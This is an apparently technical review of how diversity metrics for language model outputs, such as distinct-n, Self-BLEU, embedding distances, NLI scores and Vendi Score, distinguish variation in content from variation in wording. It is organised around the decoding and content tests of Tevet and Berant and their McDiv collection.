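# Testing whether diversity metrics track content or wording

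## What diversity metrics compute, and how content differs from form

A diversity metric takes a set of texts and returns a number for how varied they are. Researchers use such metrics to compare language models, to choose training data and, more recently, as part of the training signal for the models. The texts are usually several responses to one prompt. They can differ in what they say or in how they say it, and the number alone does not show which kind of difference produced it.

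*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) illustrates the difference between content and wording with two sets of five answers to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" Set A includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Set B includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Both sets vary in vocabulary and sentence structure, but set A contains incompatible answers and a refusal to answer, while set B gives the same answer five times. A metric that gives both sets the same score has measured their wording rather than their content.

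Content diversity is variation in what the responses say, while form diversity is variation in how they say it, through words, syntax, notation and layout. Tevet and Berant treat each as the root of a tree with finer kinds of variation below it. Two answers to "How are you today?" can differ in content because one is cheerful and the other flat, or one answers the question and the other changes the subject. A speaker can vary form by making an active sentence passive, swapping a word for a synonym, or saying "Sup bro?" instead of "How are you?"

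The line between content and form depends partly on purpose. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the variety of language model outputs, counts two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By that rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same, although one could reasonably call the names content. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use a looser standard. They asked a model they had trained for variety to name one shop for a leather wallet. Two of its four answers were Bellroy, with different reasons, and they describe those two as meaningfully distinct. But the prompt asked for a single suggestion without the reasoning behind it, and a user who wanted only the name would have received the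 same answer twice.

Content and form also do not vary independently. Tevet and Berant point out that it is fairly easy to vary the form of a message while keeping its content, but almost impossible to vary the content while keeping the form. Identical replies to the same question have the same content, so replies that differ in content must also differ in wording. The two changes can also differ in size. Replacing "yes" with "no" changes one word and the whole answer, while a thorough paraphrase can change every word without changing the answer.

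This asymmetry makes metrics that measure only wording look better than they are. In ordinary model output, a set that says more things tends to use more words, so a word count often rises with content diversity even though its formula doesn't refer to meaning. The asymmetry also means that an experimenter cannot vary the content while holding the wording fixed, but can vary the wording in both sets and the content in only one. This is why Tevet and Berant had crowdworkers write five different answers and then reword one of those answers five times.

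### Metrics computed from words

In the formulas below, $S=\{y_1,\dots,y_N\}$ is a set of $N$ responses to one prompt. Researchers score a model by averaging the metric over many prompts. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) explains that older work often took one response to each prompt in a test collection and scored the pooled responses. A chatbot that always gave the same reply to a given question, but different replies to different questions, could do well on the pooled score despite having no diversity on any single prompt.

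The simplest family counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams in the set that are not repetitions:

$$\text{distinct-}n(S)=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in } S}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in } S}$$

Distinct-n measures only verbal repetition. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced it to address dull chatbot replies. The measure divides the number of distinct single words or word pairs by the total number of generated words, so that long sentences gain no advantage. In the paper's experiment with film dialogue, four stock strings such as "I don't know" made up 32% of the standard model's replies. Counting repeated words was a sensible way to detect this kind of literal repetition.

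The same count fails on paraphrases, as a small invented example shows. Suppose that somebody asks where to go on holiday. One set of answers recommends Rome three times:

- Go and see Rome.
- Rome gets my vote.
- Try the Italian capital.

These sentences contain twelve words. "Rome" occurs twice and every other word once, so there are eleven different words, and distinct-1 is $11/12\approx0.92$. A second set recommends three cities:

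- You should visit Rome.
- You should visit Cairo.
- You should visit Oslo.

This set also has twelve words, but only six different ones: "you", "should", "visit" and the three names. Its distinct-1 is $6/12=0.50$, so the set with one recommendation scores much higher than the set with three. Counting word pairs doesn't fix this. All nine pairs in the Rome set are different, which gives a distinct-2 of 1.00, while the three-city set has five different pairs out of nine, or 0.56.

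Length is a separate problem, because a longer text repeats more of its words regardless of its content. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from the same number of random draws from the vocabulary. This removes a bias against long outputs but doesn't account for paraphrase.

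Self-BLEU compares whole responses with one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a sentence's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) adapted BLEU in *Texygen*, a platform for testing text generators. They score each generated sentence using all the others as references, then average the scores.

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

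Self-BLEU is higher when outputs share more phrases, so a high score means low diversity. Zhu and colleagues wanted it to detect mode collapse, in which a generator produces one sample or a small family of near copies. On the holiday answers, with phrases of up to three words, Self-BLEU is 0.63 for the three answers naming different cities. It is zero for the three ways of recommending Rome, because no two of those sentences share a pair of consecutive words. Self-BLEU therefore also ranks the Rome set as more diverse.

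### From pairs of responses to a set

Self-BLEU is one case of a more general recipe. Given any symmetric function $m_{\text{sim}}$ that scores how similar two texts are, Tevet and Berant build a diversity metric by averaging the similarity over all pairs and reversing the sign:

$$m_{\text{div}}(S)=-\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i>j}m_{\text{sim}}(y_i,y_j)$$

What this metric measures depends entirely on its similarity function. If the function compares word counts, the metric tracks wording, as distinct-n does. In the holiday example, every pair of three-city answers shares three words out of four, so the cosine similarity is 0.75 and the metric gives −0.75. The Rome set scores higher, at −0.08, because only one pair shares a word. A function trained on human ratings of similarity in meaning may give quite different results in the same formula. Tevet and Berant test both kinds of function.

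The usual choice today is an embedding model, a neural network that maps each text to a vector so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. With $e_i$ for the vector of response $y_i$, the mean cosine distance is

$$D_{\cos}(S)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

Mean pairwise distance is the previous formula plus one, with the cosine of the embeddings as the similarity. It measures how far apart the model places the responses, on average. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the most frequently used embedding-based measure in language research. The paper collects 21 such measures and sorts them by whether they aggregate distances between the vectors, describe the space the vectors occupy, compute a property of their distribution, or build a graph over them. A measure's name doesn't reliably identify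 its computation. For example, "Remote-Clique" is the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and the mean in another.

People often call these metrics semantic, but they don't always measure only meaning. An embedding captures whatever features were useful in its training, and Su and colleagues note that researchers build embeddings for style as well as for meaning. The same formula measures form when applied to a style embedding. Even a model trained for meaning can place two paraphrases some distance apart, and the average then counts that distance as diversity. A test is needed to establish how much of the measured diversity comes from wording.

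Natural language inference (NLI) offers another way to compare two responses. An NLI model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither, which is the neutral case. Stasaski and Hearst run such a model on every pair in both directions, since entailment can hold one way only, and add up the results:

$$\text{NLI}(S)=\sum_{i\neq j}s(y_i,y_j),\qquad s=\begin{cases}+1&\text{contradiction}\\ \ \ 0&\text{neutral}\\ -1&\text{entailment}\end{cases}$$

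The score reflects the logical relations between responses, provided the model labels them correctly. Each contradiction adds 1, each neutral pair adds 0 and each entailment subtracts 1, so two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment give $2+0-1=1$. A second version multiplies each +1 or −1 by the probability the model assigned to its prediction, so less confident predictions count for less. Because the score is a sum, not an average, its possible range grows with the number of responses, and only scores for sets of equal size are comparable.

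Paraphrases entail each other, so an accurate model would give the Rome set −6, the lowest possible score for three responses. The three-city set would score zero, because recommending Rome does not contradict recommending Oslo, and all six comparisons are strictly neutral. This ranking is correct, but the metric is better suited to questions whose answers can contradict each other than to requests for ideas, where ten unrelated suggestions may not contradict each other at all. Stasaski and Hearst also tried counting neutral pairs as +1, which would give unrelated suggestions full credit.

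### Counting effective and actual answers

The Vendi Score starts from the same pairwise similarities and combines them in a way borrowed from ecology. Ecologists often express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species: the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. Ten equally common species give 10, and the figure drops towards 1 as a single species takes over. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, carry the idea over to collections that have no species labels. They fill an $N\times N$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair, where each item has similarity 1 to itself, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ of $K/N$. These are never negative for the similarity functions they allow, and they add up to 1, so one can treat them like shares of a population:

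$$\text{Vendi}(S)=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi Score is an effective number of different items, ranging from 1 if all responses are the same to $N$ if no two have anything in common. If an embedding model assigns a similarity of 0.8 to every pair among five paraphrases, one eigenvalue is 0.84, the other four are 0.04 each, and the score is about 1.94. Five responses with the same message therefore count as nearly two different items.

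Friedman and Dieng present the free choice of similarity function as a strength, since it lets the user specify which kind of diversity to measure. Whether the Vendi Score tracks content or wording therefore depends on that function. Researchers fill the similarity matrix $K$ with n-gram overlaps or embedding similarities, and using n-gram overlaps makes the score a metric of form. The score combines the similarities by taking the exponential of the entropy, which behaves differently from a plain average as a set grows or splits into clusters but cannot remove errors in the matrix.

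A blunter approach is to decide which responses amount to the same answer and count the groups. The NoveltyBench team annotated 1,100 pairs of responses by hand, using the test of whether a second response would benefit the user. They trained an equivalence classifier on 1,000 of them, that is, a model that takes two responses and outputs "same" or "different". On the remaining 100 pairs it agreed with the human label 79% of the time. To sort a set, the procedure of Zhang and colleagues takes the responses one by one and compares each with a random member of every existing group. The response joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one. The metric is then

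$$\text{distinct}_k=\text{number of groups among } k \text{ responses}$$

Despite its name, this metric is unrelated to distinct-n. It depends on answers rather than wording, to the extent that the classifier is accurate, and it treats every difference as equally large. Rome and Florence count as two answers, just as Rome and a week at home do. The classifier's pairwise judgments can also be inconsistent. If it matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, the count can depend on the order of the responses and which ones happen to be compared. A related metric, semantic entropy, groups responses with an NLI model instead, weights each group by the probability the language model assigns to its members, and takes the entropy of those weights. Ten samples in which nine say the same thing therefore score lower than ten split evenly between two messages, although both sets contain two groups.

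Finally, an LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to rate, compare or group responses. Given a prompt $c$ and a set of responses $S$, it can return a rating $J(c,S)\in\{1,\dots,5\}$, on the scale that Tevet and Berant gave their human raters. No formula defines this rating. The instructions to the judge define diversity, and they can state that differences in wording do not count. Whether the ratings follow those instructions has to be tested, and Su and colleagues caution that such ratings depend on the quality of the model's annotations and the design of the prompt. Researchers can also use a judge only to decide whether two responses are equivalent, and then count the groups of equivalent responses.

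The table below applies several of these formulas to the two sets of holiday answers. The last two rows assume we can always tell correctly whether two answers recommend the same city, which no real classifier or judge guarantees.

| Metric | Rome, worded three ways | Three cities, worded one way | Set ranked as more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | Rome |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | Rome |
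| Self-BLEU, phrases up to three words (lower is more diverse) | 0.00 | 0.63 | Rome |
| Negated mean similarity of word counts | −0.08 | −0.75 | Rome |
| Vendi Score on similarity of word counts | 2.94 | 1.76 | Rome |
| Vendi Score on "same city" | 1.00 | 3.00 | Three cities |
| Number of groups on "same city" | 1 | 3 | Three cities |

The Vendi Score appears in the table twice, and changing only its similarity function reverses the verdict. The more elaborate mathematics of a metric is therefore weak evidence about whether it tracks content. That depends on how the metric compares two responses. When it uses embeddings, an NLI model, a classifier or a judge, a trained model makes the comparison, and nobody can determine that model's behavior from a formula.

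### A diversity score as a reward

These differences become more serious when the score is used as a training target. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. A reward function gives each response a number, and the update makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less so. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as, but nothing else favours variety. If one kind of answer gets the highest reward, the policy can give it on almost every attempt, and trained models do tend to do this. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. They found an average of 8.13 different groups before alignment, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and 2.58 after it. Quality rose from 1.28 to 7.62 on an automatic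 scale, so some of the lost variety was presumably bad text. But two or three ideas are too few for a user who wants ten for a story. Training can suffer too, because a policy that always makes the same attempt has little chance of discovering a better one. The direct remedy is to add a diversity score to the reward, so that the policy is also rewarded for responses that differ from its others.

For this purpose a score for the whole set is not enough, since the update needs a number for each response. Li and colleagues use the average distance from one response to all the others, and multiply the quality reward $r$ by it:

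$$\text{Div}(y_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j),\qquad r_{\text{div}}(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\text{Norm}\big(\text{Div}(y_i)\big)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if an equivalence classifier labels two responses as different and 0 if it labels them as the same, and Norm rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a short joke about programming. Two of the four responses play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two each differ from all the rest. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the three others, so its diversity is 2/3, while the remaining two jokes each get 1. Suppose that all four have a quality of 0.9 and that rescaling doesn't change the diversity values. An update based on quality alone would favor none of the jokes, since none is above average. Multiplying quality by diversity gives 0.6 for each "bug" joke and 0.9 for each of the others, so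 training shifts probability from the repeated joke to the rarer ones.

Li and colleagues multiply the two rewards because their scales differ, and with a plain sum the policy may optimize one and neglect the other. Multiplying also means that a worthless response gains nothing by being unusual. For example, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem has a quality of zero, so its reward is zero however original it is. But a good response could still earn the diversity bonus through new wording alone. If $d$ measured overlap in vocabulary, the policy could earn the full bonus with four rewordings of the "bug" joke, and the asymmetry between content and form makes that easier than finding three more jokes.

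## The decoding test and the content test

Tevet and Berant proposed a general procedure for measuring how sensitive a diversity metric is to content and to wording. They use the metric to score sets of responses whose diversity was controlled in advance, then check whether the scores track that diversity. In the decoding test, a language model writes the responses, and a sampling setting controls how varied they are. In the content test, people write the responses, with instructions to vary either the content or only the wording. The two tests rank the metrics in nearly opposite order.

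### From a diversity parameter to a test score

The procedure has four steps:

1. A tester, which can be a person or a model, receives a context $c$, such as a question or the beginning of a story, together with a value of a diversity parameter $d$.
2. The tester writes a set of responses $S_{c,d}$ at that level of diversity.
3. The metric scores the set without access to $d$.
4. After many sets, the experimenter computes the Spearman correlation between the parameter and the scores.

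Tevet and Berant illustrate this with film reviews. The context is the name of a film, the parameter is the number of different sentiments the reviews should express, and a person writes the reviews. A metric whose scores rise with the parameter is sensitive to diversity of sentiment.

Spearman's correlation replaces every value by its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks:

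$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(\operatorname{rank}(d),\operatorname{rank}(m)\big)}{\sigma_{\operatorname{rank}(d)}\,\sigma_{\operatorname{rank}(m)}}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the metric puts the sets in the same order as the parameter, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Tevet and Berant chose it because they want metrics that rank texts correctly. However, $\rho$ ignores the size of the differences, so a metric can have a $\rho$ of 1 even if its scores range only from 0.97 to 0.99.

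In the content test the parameter has just two values, low and high, and a second statistic becomes available. Pick a cutoff $\eta$, call every set above it "high" and every other set "low", and count how many calls are right. The best single-threshold accuracy is the highest share of correct calls that any cutoff achieves:

$$\text{accuracy}^{*}=\max_{\eta}\ \frac{\text{number of sets that the cutoff }\eta\text{ classifies correctly}}{\text{number of sets}}$$

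Suppose two low sets score 0.70 and 0.85 and two high sets score 0.80 and 0.90. A cutoff of 0.75 classifies three of the four correctly, and no cutoff does better, so the accuracy is 0.75. With classes of equal size, the lowest possible accuracy is 0.50. The experimenter picks the cutoff after seeing the labels, so the accuracy measures how well the metric separates these particular sets and slightly overestimates how well it would separate new ones.

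The two tests do not share a scale. When half the sets are "low" and half are "high", the labels impose no order within each half, and even a metric that separates the halves perfectly reaches a Spearman correlation of only about 0.87, provided it gives no tied scores. Under the same conditions a simple conversion holds:

$$P(\text{a random high set outscores a random low set})=\frac12+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt3}$$

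In the content test, a correlation of 0.34 means that the metric orders about 70% of such pairs correctly, and a correlation of 0.85 means about 99%. In the decoding test, where the parameter takes a hundred values, the highest possible correlation is close to 1.

A low correlation may mean either that the metric is insensitive to the kind of diversity in question or that the parameter fails to control it. The framework alone can't distinguish these causes, so a low correlation in the decoding test doesn't by itself show that the metric is insensitive.

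The framework also covers only variation among responses to a single context. Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, describe a chatbot that gives varied replies to one message, then nearly the same set of replies to another. Each set looks diverse, but the chatbot hardly adapts to what people tell it. Their metric groups replies to many contexts into clusters of similar meaning and computes the entropy of the cluster sizes. They therefore validated it differently, by asking people to compare pools of replies from eight combinations of model and sampling method.

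### Sweeping the temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a score $z_i$ to every token in its vocabulary, and the temperature $\tau$ determines how those scores become probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the few best-scoring tokens. A high one spreads it over many, including bad ones.

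Tevet and Berant varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 in 100 steps on three tasks, each giving the writer more freedom than the last. The tasks were to end a story given its first four sentences, reply to a Reddit comment, and continue a line of film dialogue from its first three words. MASS, a model they trained further on each dataset, wrote the story endings and replies. GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, wrote the dialogue continuations. For each task they generated 1,000 sets of ten responses, with ten sets at each temperature, and computed the correlation on random samples of 200 sets.

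One story in the data stops after a man calls the authorities about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, seven of the ten endings are the sentence "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings include "It turned out to be a mechanic" and "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." The second set is more varied, partly because it includes nonsense.

Distinct-n, averaged over phrases of one to five words, correlated with temperature at 0.76 for story endings, 0.89 for replies and 0.91 for continuations. A metric that averages similarities from Sentence-BERT, a 2019 embedding model, over all pairs of texts reached 0.65, 0.80 and 0.74. Human ratings of the diversity of whole sets reached 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79, so distinct-n tracked temperature better than people did. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly makes superficial changes to the text. They reason that people judge diversity largely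 by content, so if temperature mainly changed content, human ratings should track it at least as well as distinct-n does.

Two of their own results weaken this inference. First, the advantage of word counts depends on using ranks. On the reply task, a metric based on n-gram overlap rises to high values at low temperatures and then flattens out. Its ordinary (Pearson) correlation with temperature is 0.60, against 0.77 for the human ratings. Second, when people saw two sets side by side and judged which was more diverse, their judgements correlated with the difference in temperature at 0.87, 0.89 and 0.89, while distinct-n reached 0.88, 0.86 and 0.91. Some of the human deficit in the main experiment may therefore come from the difficulty of giving consistent absolute ratings rather than from a lack of content differences.

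It is safer to conclude that the decoding test can't separate content from form, because temperature changes both. Stasaski and Hearst note that the sets can contain exact duplicates, so a set with little diversity of meaning may also have little diversity of wording. Any metric that detects repetition will do well on the test. A metric could correlate highly with temperature by measuring content, measuring form, or responding to the gibberish generated at high temperatures.

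Other sampling parameters can have the opposite problem of controlling too little. In top-k sampling, the model samples only from the $k$ most probable tokens. Tevet and Berant varied $k$ from 1 to 30,000, and on story endings no automatic metric had a correlation above 0.23 with the logarithm of $k$. When every metric fails, the problem is more likely to be the parameter than the metrics, and they conclude that $k$ represents diversity less reliably than temperature does.

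### Five answers, or one answer five times

For the content test, Tevet and Berant replaced the model with crowdworkers. Each worker wrote five responses to a context "with as different content and structure as possible", then picked one and rephrased it five times, preserving the content and changing the form. Tevet and Berant labeled the first set "high" and the second "low", and collected 100 sets of each kind for each of the three tasks. Because the same people wrote both kinds of set for the same contexts, the labels should not be predictable from the topic or the writer's skill.

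The table shows the results alongside those of the decoding test. BERT-STS is a model trained on human ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning, and BERTScore compares two sentences using embeddings of their individual words. Each cell gives the Spearman correlations for story endings, replies and continuations, in that order.

| Metric | Decoding test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 / 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.34 / 0.33 |
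| N-gram cosine | 0.71 / 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.33 / 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 / 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.59 / 0.49 / 0.40 |
| BERT-STS | 0.64 / 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.60 / 0.46 / 0.65 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.59 / 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 / 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.63 / 0.78 |

When the results are converted to pairwise comparisons, distinct-n ranks a random high-diversity set above a random low-diversity one 83%, 70% and 69% of the time. Sentence-BERT does so 94%, 84% and 89% of the time, and people 99%, 86% and 95%. The metrics that compare meanings improve relative to those that compare words, as they should if the test works.

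Distinct-n still does much better than chance, especially on stories, where the best cutoff classifies 77% of the sets correctly. This is probably because changing the content tends to change the words too. Five different endings mention more people, objects and events than five versions of one ending do. Anyone who validated distinct-n on ordinary text like this could mistake it for a mediocre measure of content.

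Tevet and Berant conclude that people are substantially better than any automatic metric at detecting content diversity. Their conclusion applies to the metrics of 2020, and the margin depended on the task. On replies, people scored 0.63 and sentence-BERT scored 0.59. The human score was also well below the ceiling of 0.87, so either the raters were inconsistent or some of the reply sets don't clearly fit their labels.

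The instructions also have a weakness. Tevet and Berant wanted form to be equally varied in both classes, so they encouraged varied wording in both. But workers writing a high set were asked for different content as well as different structures, so they had five messages to work with, while workers writing a low set had to find five structures for one message. To check whether form was balanced, Tevet and Berant asked raters to judge only the variety of form. If form were equally varied in the two classes and raters could isolate it, these ratings would not correlate with the label. They correlated at 0.35 for stories, 0.56 for replies and 0.40 for continuations. Tevet and Berant regard these values as low compared with those for the overall diversity ratings, and take them as confirmation that form is similar in the two classes. This is reasonable for stories, where the overall ratings correlated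 at 0.85, but hard to accept for replies, where they correlated at 0.63, close to the 0.56 for form. Either the high sets were more varied in form, or the raters could not keep content out of their judgement.

### McDiv and its balanced subset

Tevet and Berant then collected more sets by the same method and released them as McDiv, short for Metrics for Content Diversity. It has about 6,000 sets of five responses, 2,000 for each task. Distinct-n correlates with the McDiv label at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.48 on the three tasks, so its success on the 200 story sets was not due to the small sample.

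To remove the help that wording gives, they selected a subset of 3,000 sets in which distinct-n carries no information about the label. The selection works as follows:

1. Sort all the sets by their distinct-n score, regardless of label.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups of 40.
3. From each group, draw the same number of high and low sets at random. A group with 35 high sets and 5 low ones can contribute at most 5 of each.

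Within a group all the scores are similar, and after the draw each group has as many high sets as low ones. The two classes therefore end up with nearly the same distribution of distinct-n. An invented example with twelve sets and groups of four shows the mechanism:

| Group | Sets in order of distinct-n | Drawn from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low 0.70, low 0.72, high 0.74, low 0.76 | one low, one high |
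| 2 | low 0.80, high 0.82, low 0.84, high 0.86 | two low, two high |
| 3 | high 0.90, high 0.92, low 0.94, high 0.96 | one low, one high |

Before the selection, the low sets average 0.79 and the high sets 0.87, and the best cutoff classifies nine of the twelve correctly. If the draw picks the low set at 0.72 from the first group and the high set at 0.92 from the third, the averages become 0.825 and 0.835, and the best cutoff classifies five of the eight correctly. With larger groups and thousands of sets, the remaining gap almost disappears.

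The next table compares the full collection with the subset, again in the order of story endings, replies and continuations.

| Metric | McDiv, all sets | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.48 | −0.002 / −0.002 / −0.003 |
| N-gram cosine | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.04 / 0.08 / 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.60 / 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.33 / 0.35 |
| BERT-STS | 0.57 / 0.61 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.39 / 0.68 |
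| Sentence-BERT | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.53 / 0.73 |

The near-zero values for distinct-n result from how the subset was selected, so they are not a finding. BERTScore's correlation falls by between a third and two fifths, which suggests that much of its apparent sensitivity to content came from differences in vocabulary. Sentence-BERT's falls by between 9% and 22%. Human ratings held up best. On a random sample from the subset, they reached 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75 for sentence-BERT on the same sets.

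Some of the lost correlation may come from the selection itself. Where distinct-n is low, most sets are rephrasings, so the procedure keeps the few high sets and discards many low ones. Where distinct-n is high, it keeps the few rephrasings. The subset therefore overrepresents different answers in repetitive language and rephrasings in unusually varied language. Wording is misleading in these cases, and they are a better model of what a diversity reward might encourage than the average McDiv set is. But because they are overrepresented, a correlation on the subset doesn't estimate how the metric would do on ordinary text. The selection also splits the original pairs by drawing each set separately. A worker's high set can stay in while the matching low set drops out, so the two classes no longer share exactly the same contexts and writers.

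### Differences that the balancing leaves in place

The subset is balanced on distinct-n, which is only one measure of form. The n-gram cosine still correlates with the label at 0.22 on continuations, so it orders about 63% of random pairs correctly. Both metrics use only words, but repetition affects them differently. Distinct-n falls by the same amount whether a word occurs twice in one response or once in each of two responses. The cosine rises only in the second case, because only then do the responses become more alike. Balancing distinct-n therefore doesn't guarantee balance on the cosine, let alone on syntax, length or register.

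Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found a larger difference while testing their own metric. They used a language model to measure how surprising each response is, given only its context. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. In a sample of 200 story sets from the balanced subset, surprise averaged 1.15 bits per byte for rephrasings and 0.98 for different answers. The rephrasings were also shorter, averaging 46.5 bytes against 52.7. The gap in surprise persisted among responses of similar length, except among the longest.

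This has nothing to do with diversity, since each response is measured on its own. Khoriaty and colleagues trace it to the step where workers chose which answer to rephrase. They believe workers tended to pick specific or dramatic endings. In one of their examples, a story about a basketball team that has just tied the game ends with "He scored winner." That sentence suggests another possible cause. People who must reword a short sentence five times may start to write awkward English. The rephrasings would then differ from the other sets in form, and the balancing would have missed the difference.

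The consequence is visible in one of their baselines, a coherence score that is high when each response is predictable to the language model. The score does not compare responses with each other. On the story sets of the balanced subset, it correlates with the label at 0.25, and its best cutoff classifies 64% of the sets correctly, the same as BERT-STS, which does compare meanings. On replies and continuations the correlation is much weaker, at 0.08 and 0.14. A new metric that uses a language model's probabilities can therefore score higher on the story task without detecting any diversity, and its result there is hard to interpret without this baseline.

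### Entailment and contradiction

Stasaski and Hearst ran their entailment-based metric on the reply task in both of the original tests, with 200 sets in each. They did not use the 6,000 sets of McDiv or its balanced subset, so all the doubts about form in the first content test also apply to their results.

The basic version, contradictions minus entailments, correlated with the content label at 0.59, the same as sentence-BERT. The confidence-weighted version reached 0.62, just below the 0.63 for human ratings. Stasaski and Hearst call this the state of the art, but they add that the confidence intervals overlap for both versions, sentence-BERT and the human ratings. 200 sets are too few to rank the four.

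In the decoding test, the basic version scored 0.58 and the confidence version 0.44, while distinct-n scored 0.89. Changing the temperature is much more likely to change a reply's wording than to turn the reply into its contradiction, so a metric that ignores most changes of wording should respond weakly. A low score in this test therefore doesn't count against a metric of content.

Stasaski and Hearst also correlated the separate counts with human ratings of the same content-test sets. The correlation was 0.46 for contradictions, −0.08 for neutral pairs and −0.65 for entailments, the last as strong as the full metric's 0.64. Counting entailments and ignoring contradictions would therefore have done about as well as the full metric on this test, because every low set consists of paraphrases. A metric that recognises paraphrases can label the sets without measuring how different the other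 responses are. The content test shows whether a metric can tell one message from several. It contains no sets with two or three messages, and no comparison between answers that differ slightly and answers that differ completely.

The version that gives neutral pairs full credit has published results of 0.24 on the content test and 0.72 on the decoding test. Stasaski and Hearst's suggestion that neutral predictions may capture variety of wording rests on this version, but its figures call for caution. Five replies give twenty comparisons, so if contradictions and neutral pairs each add 1 and entailments subtract 1, the score equals 20 minus twice the number of entailments. The score must then rank the sets in exactly the reverse order of the entailment count, and its correlation with human ratings should be 0.65. The published value is 0.40, and the two numbers can't both follow from the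 formula as printed.

### Metrics tested in 2026

The models in these tests are outdated. GPT-2 and MASS generated the decoding sets, and the neural metrics of 2020 were built on BERT and its immediate successors, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current embedding model would perform. The human-written sets are less dated, but they consist of single short sentences and are of little use for judging how metrics handle page-long answers. Researchers still use both collections to validate new metrics.

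Khoriaty and colleagues used all of them for a metric based on prediction. If responses are repetitive, a language model that has already read some of them should find the next one easy to predict. If they are diverse, the earlier ones should help little. With $N$ responses to a context $c$, they measure the surprise of the last response given all the others, average it over 50 random orders, and multiply it by the coherence score so that random noise doesn't count as diverse:

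$$D(S)=\text{coherence}(S)\times\frac{-\log_2 p(y_N\mid c,y_1,\dots,y_{N-1})}{\text{bytes in }y_N}$$

The probabilities come from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters. On the full McDiv collection, the metric's correlation was 0.52 for story endings, 0.50 for replies and 0.73 for continuations. On the balanced subset, it was 0.32, 0.35 and 0.64. Sentence-BERT's correlation is higher in all six cases, and twice as high on the balanced story endings.

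If anything, the comparison favors the new metric. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this formula after seeing how several candidates did on the whole benchmark, without holding back any sets for an independent check. They also expect that the coherence factor helps partly because of the accidental difference between the two classes. On the balanced stories, the surprise term alone reaches only 0.12, while the product reaches 0.32.

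They had hoped that stronger language models would give better measurements because they detect subtler patterns, but a model with 30 billion parameters did slightly worse on 11 of 12 comparisons based on human-written sets. They treat this result as preliminary because they did not rerun the model after fixing a bug in their code. An embedding model from 2019 still has the best scores, though they took the rival scores from Tevet and Berant's published data and did not test a recent embedding model on the same sets.

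Without the coherence factor, the surprise term correlates with temperature at 0.78, 0.92 and 0.93, slightly better than distinct-n. Khoriaty and colleagues give this result no weight, because raising the temperature directly makes the text more random, and a measure of unpredictability is bound to rise with it. They report the decoding test only for completeness.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, make the opposite choice. They evaluate a metric of "semantic diversity" on the decoding sets, with temperature as a stand-in for the diversity of the output and human ratings as a second target. Their metric, PLDiv, describes the shape of a cloud of embeddings. In the form they use for these texts, it finds the minimum spanning tree $T$, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the points, and adds up the squared lengths $w(e)$ of its links:

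$$\text{PLDiv}(S)=\frac14\sum_{e\in T}w(e)^2$$

*Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) reports results for PLDiv with four embedding models, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding-4B. With every embedding model, PLDiv predicted the temperature with lower error than the other three metrics. Its error in predicting human ratings was among the lowest.

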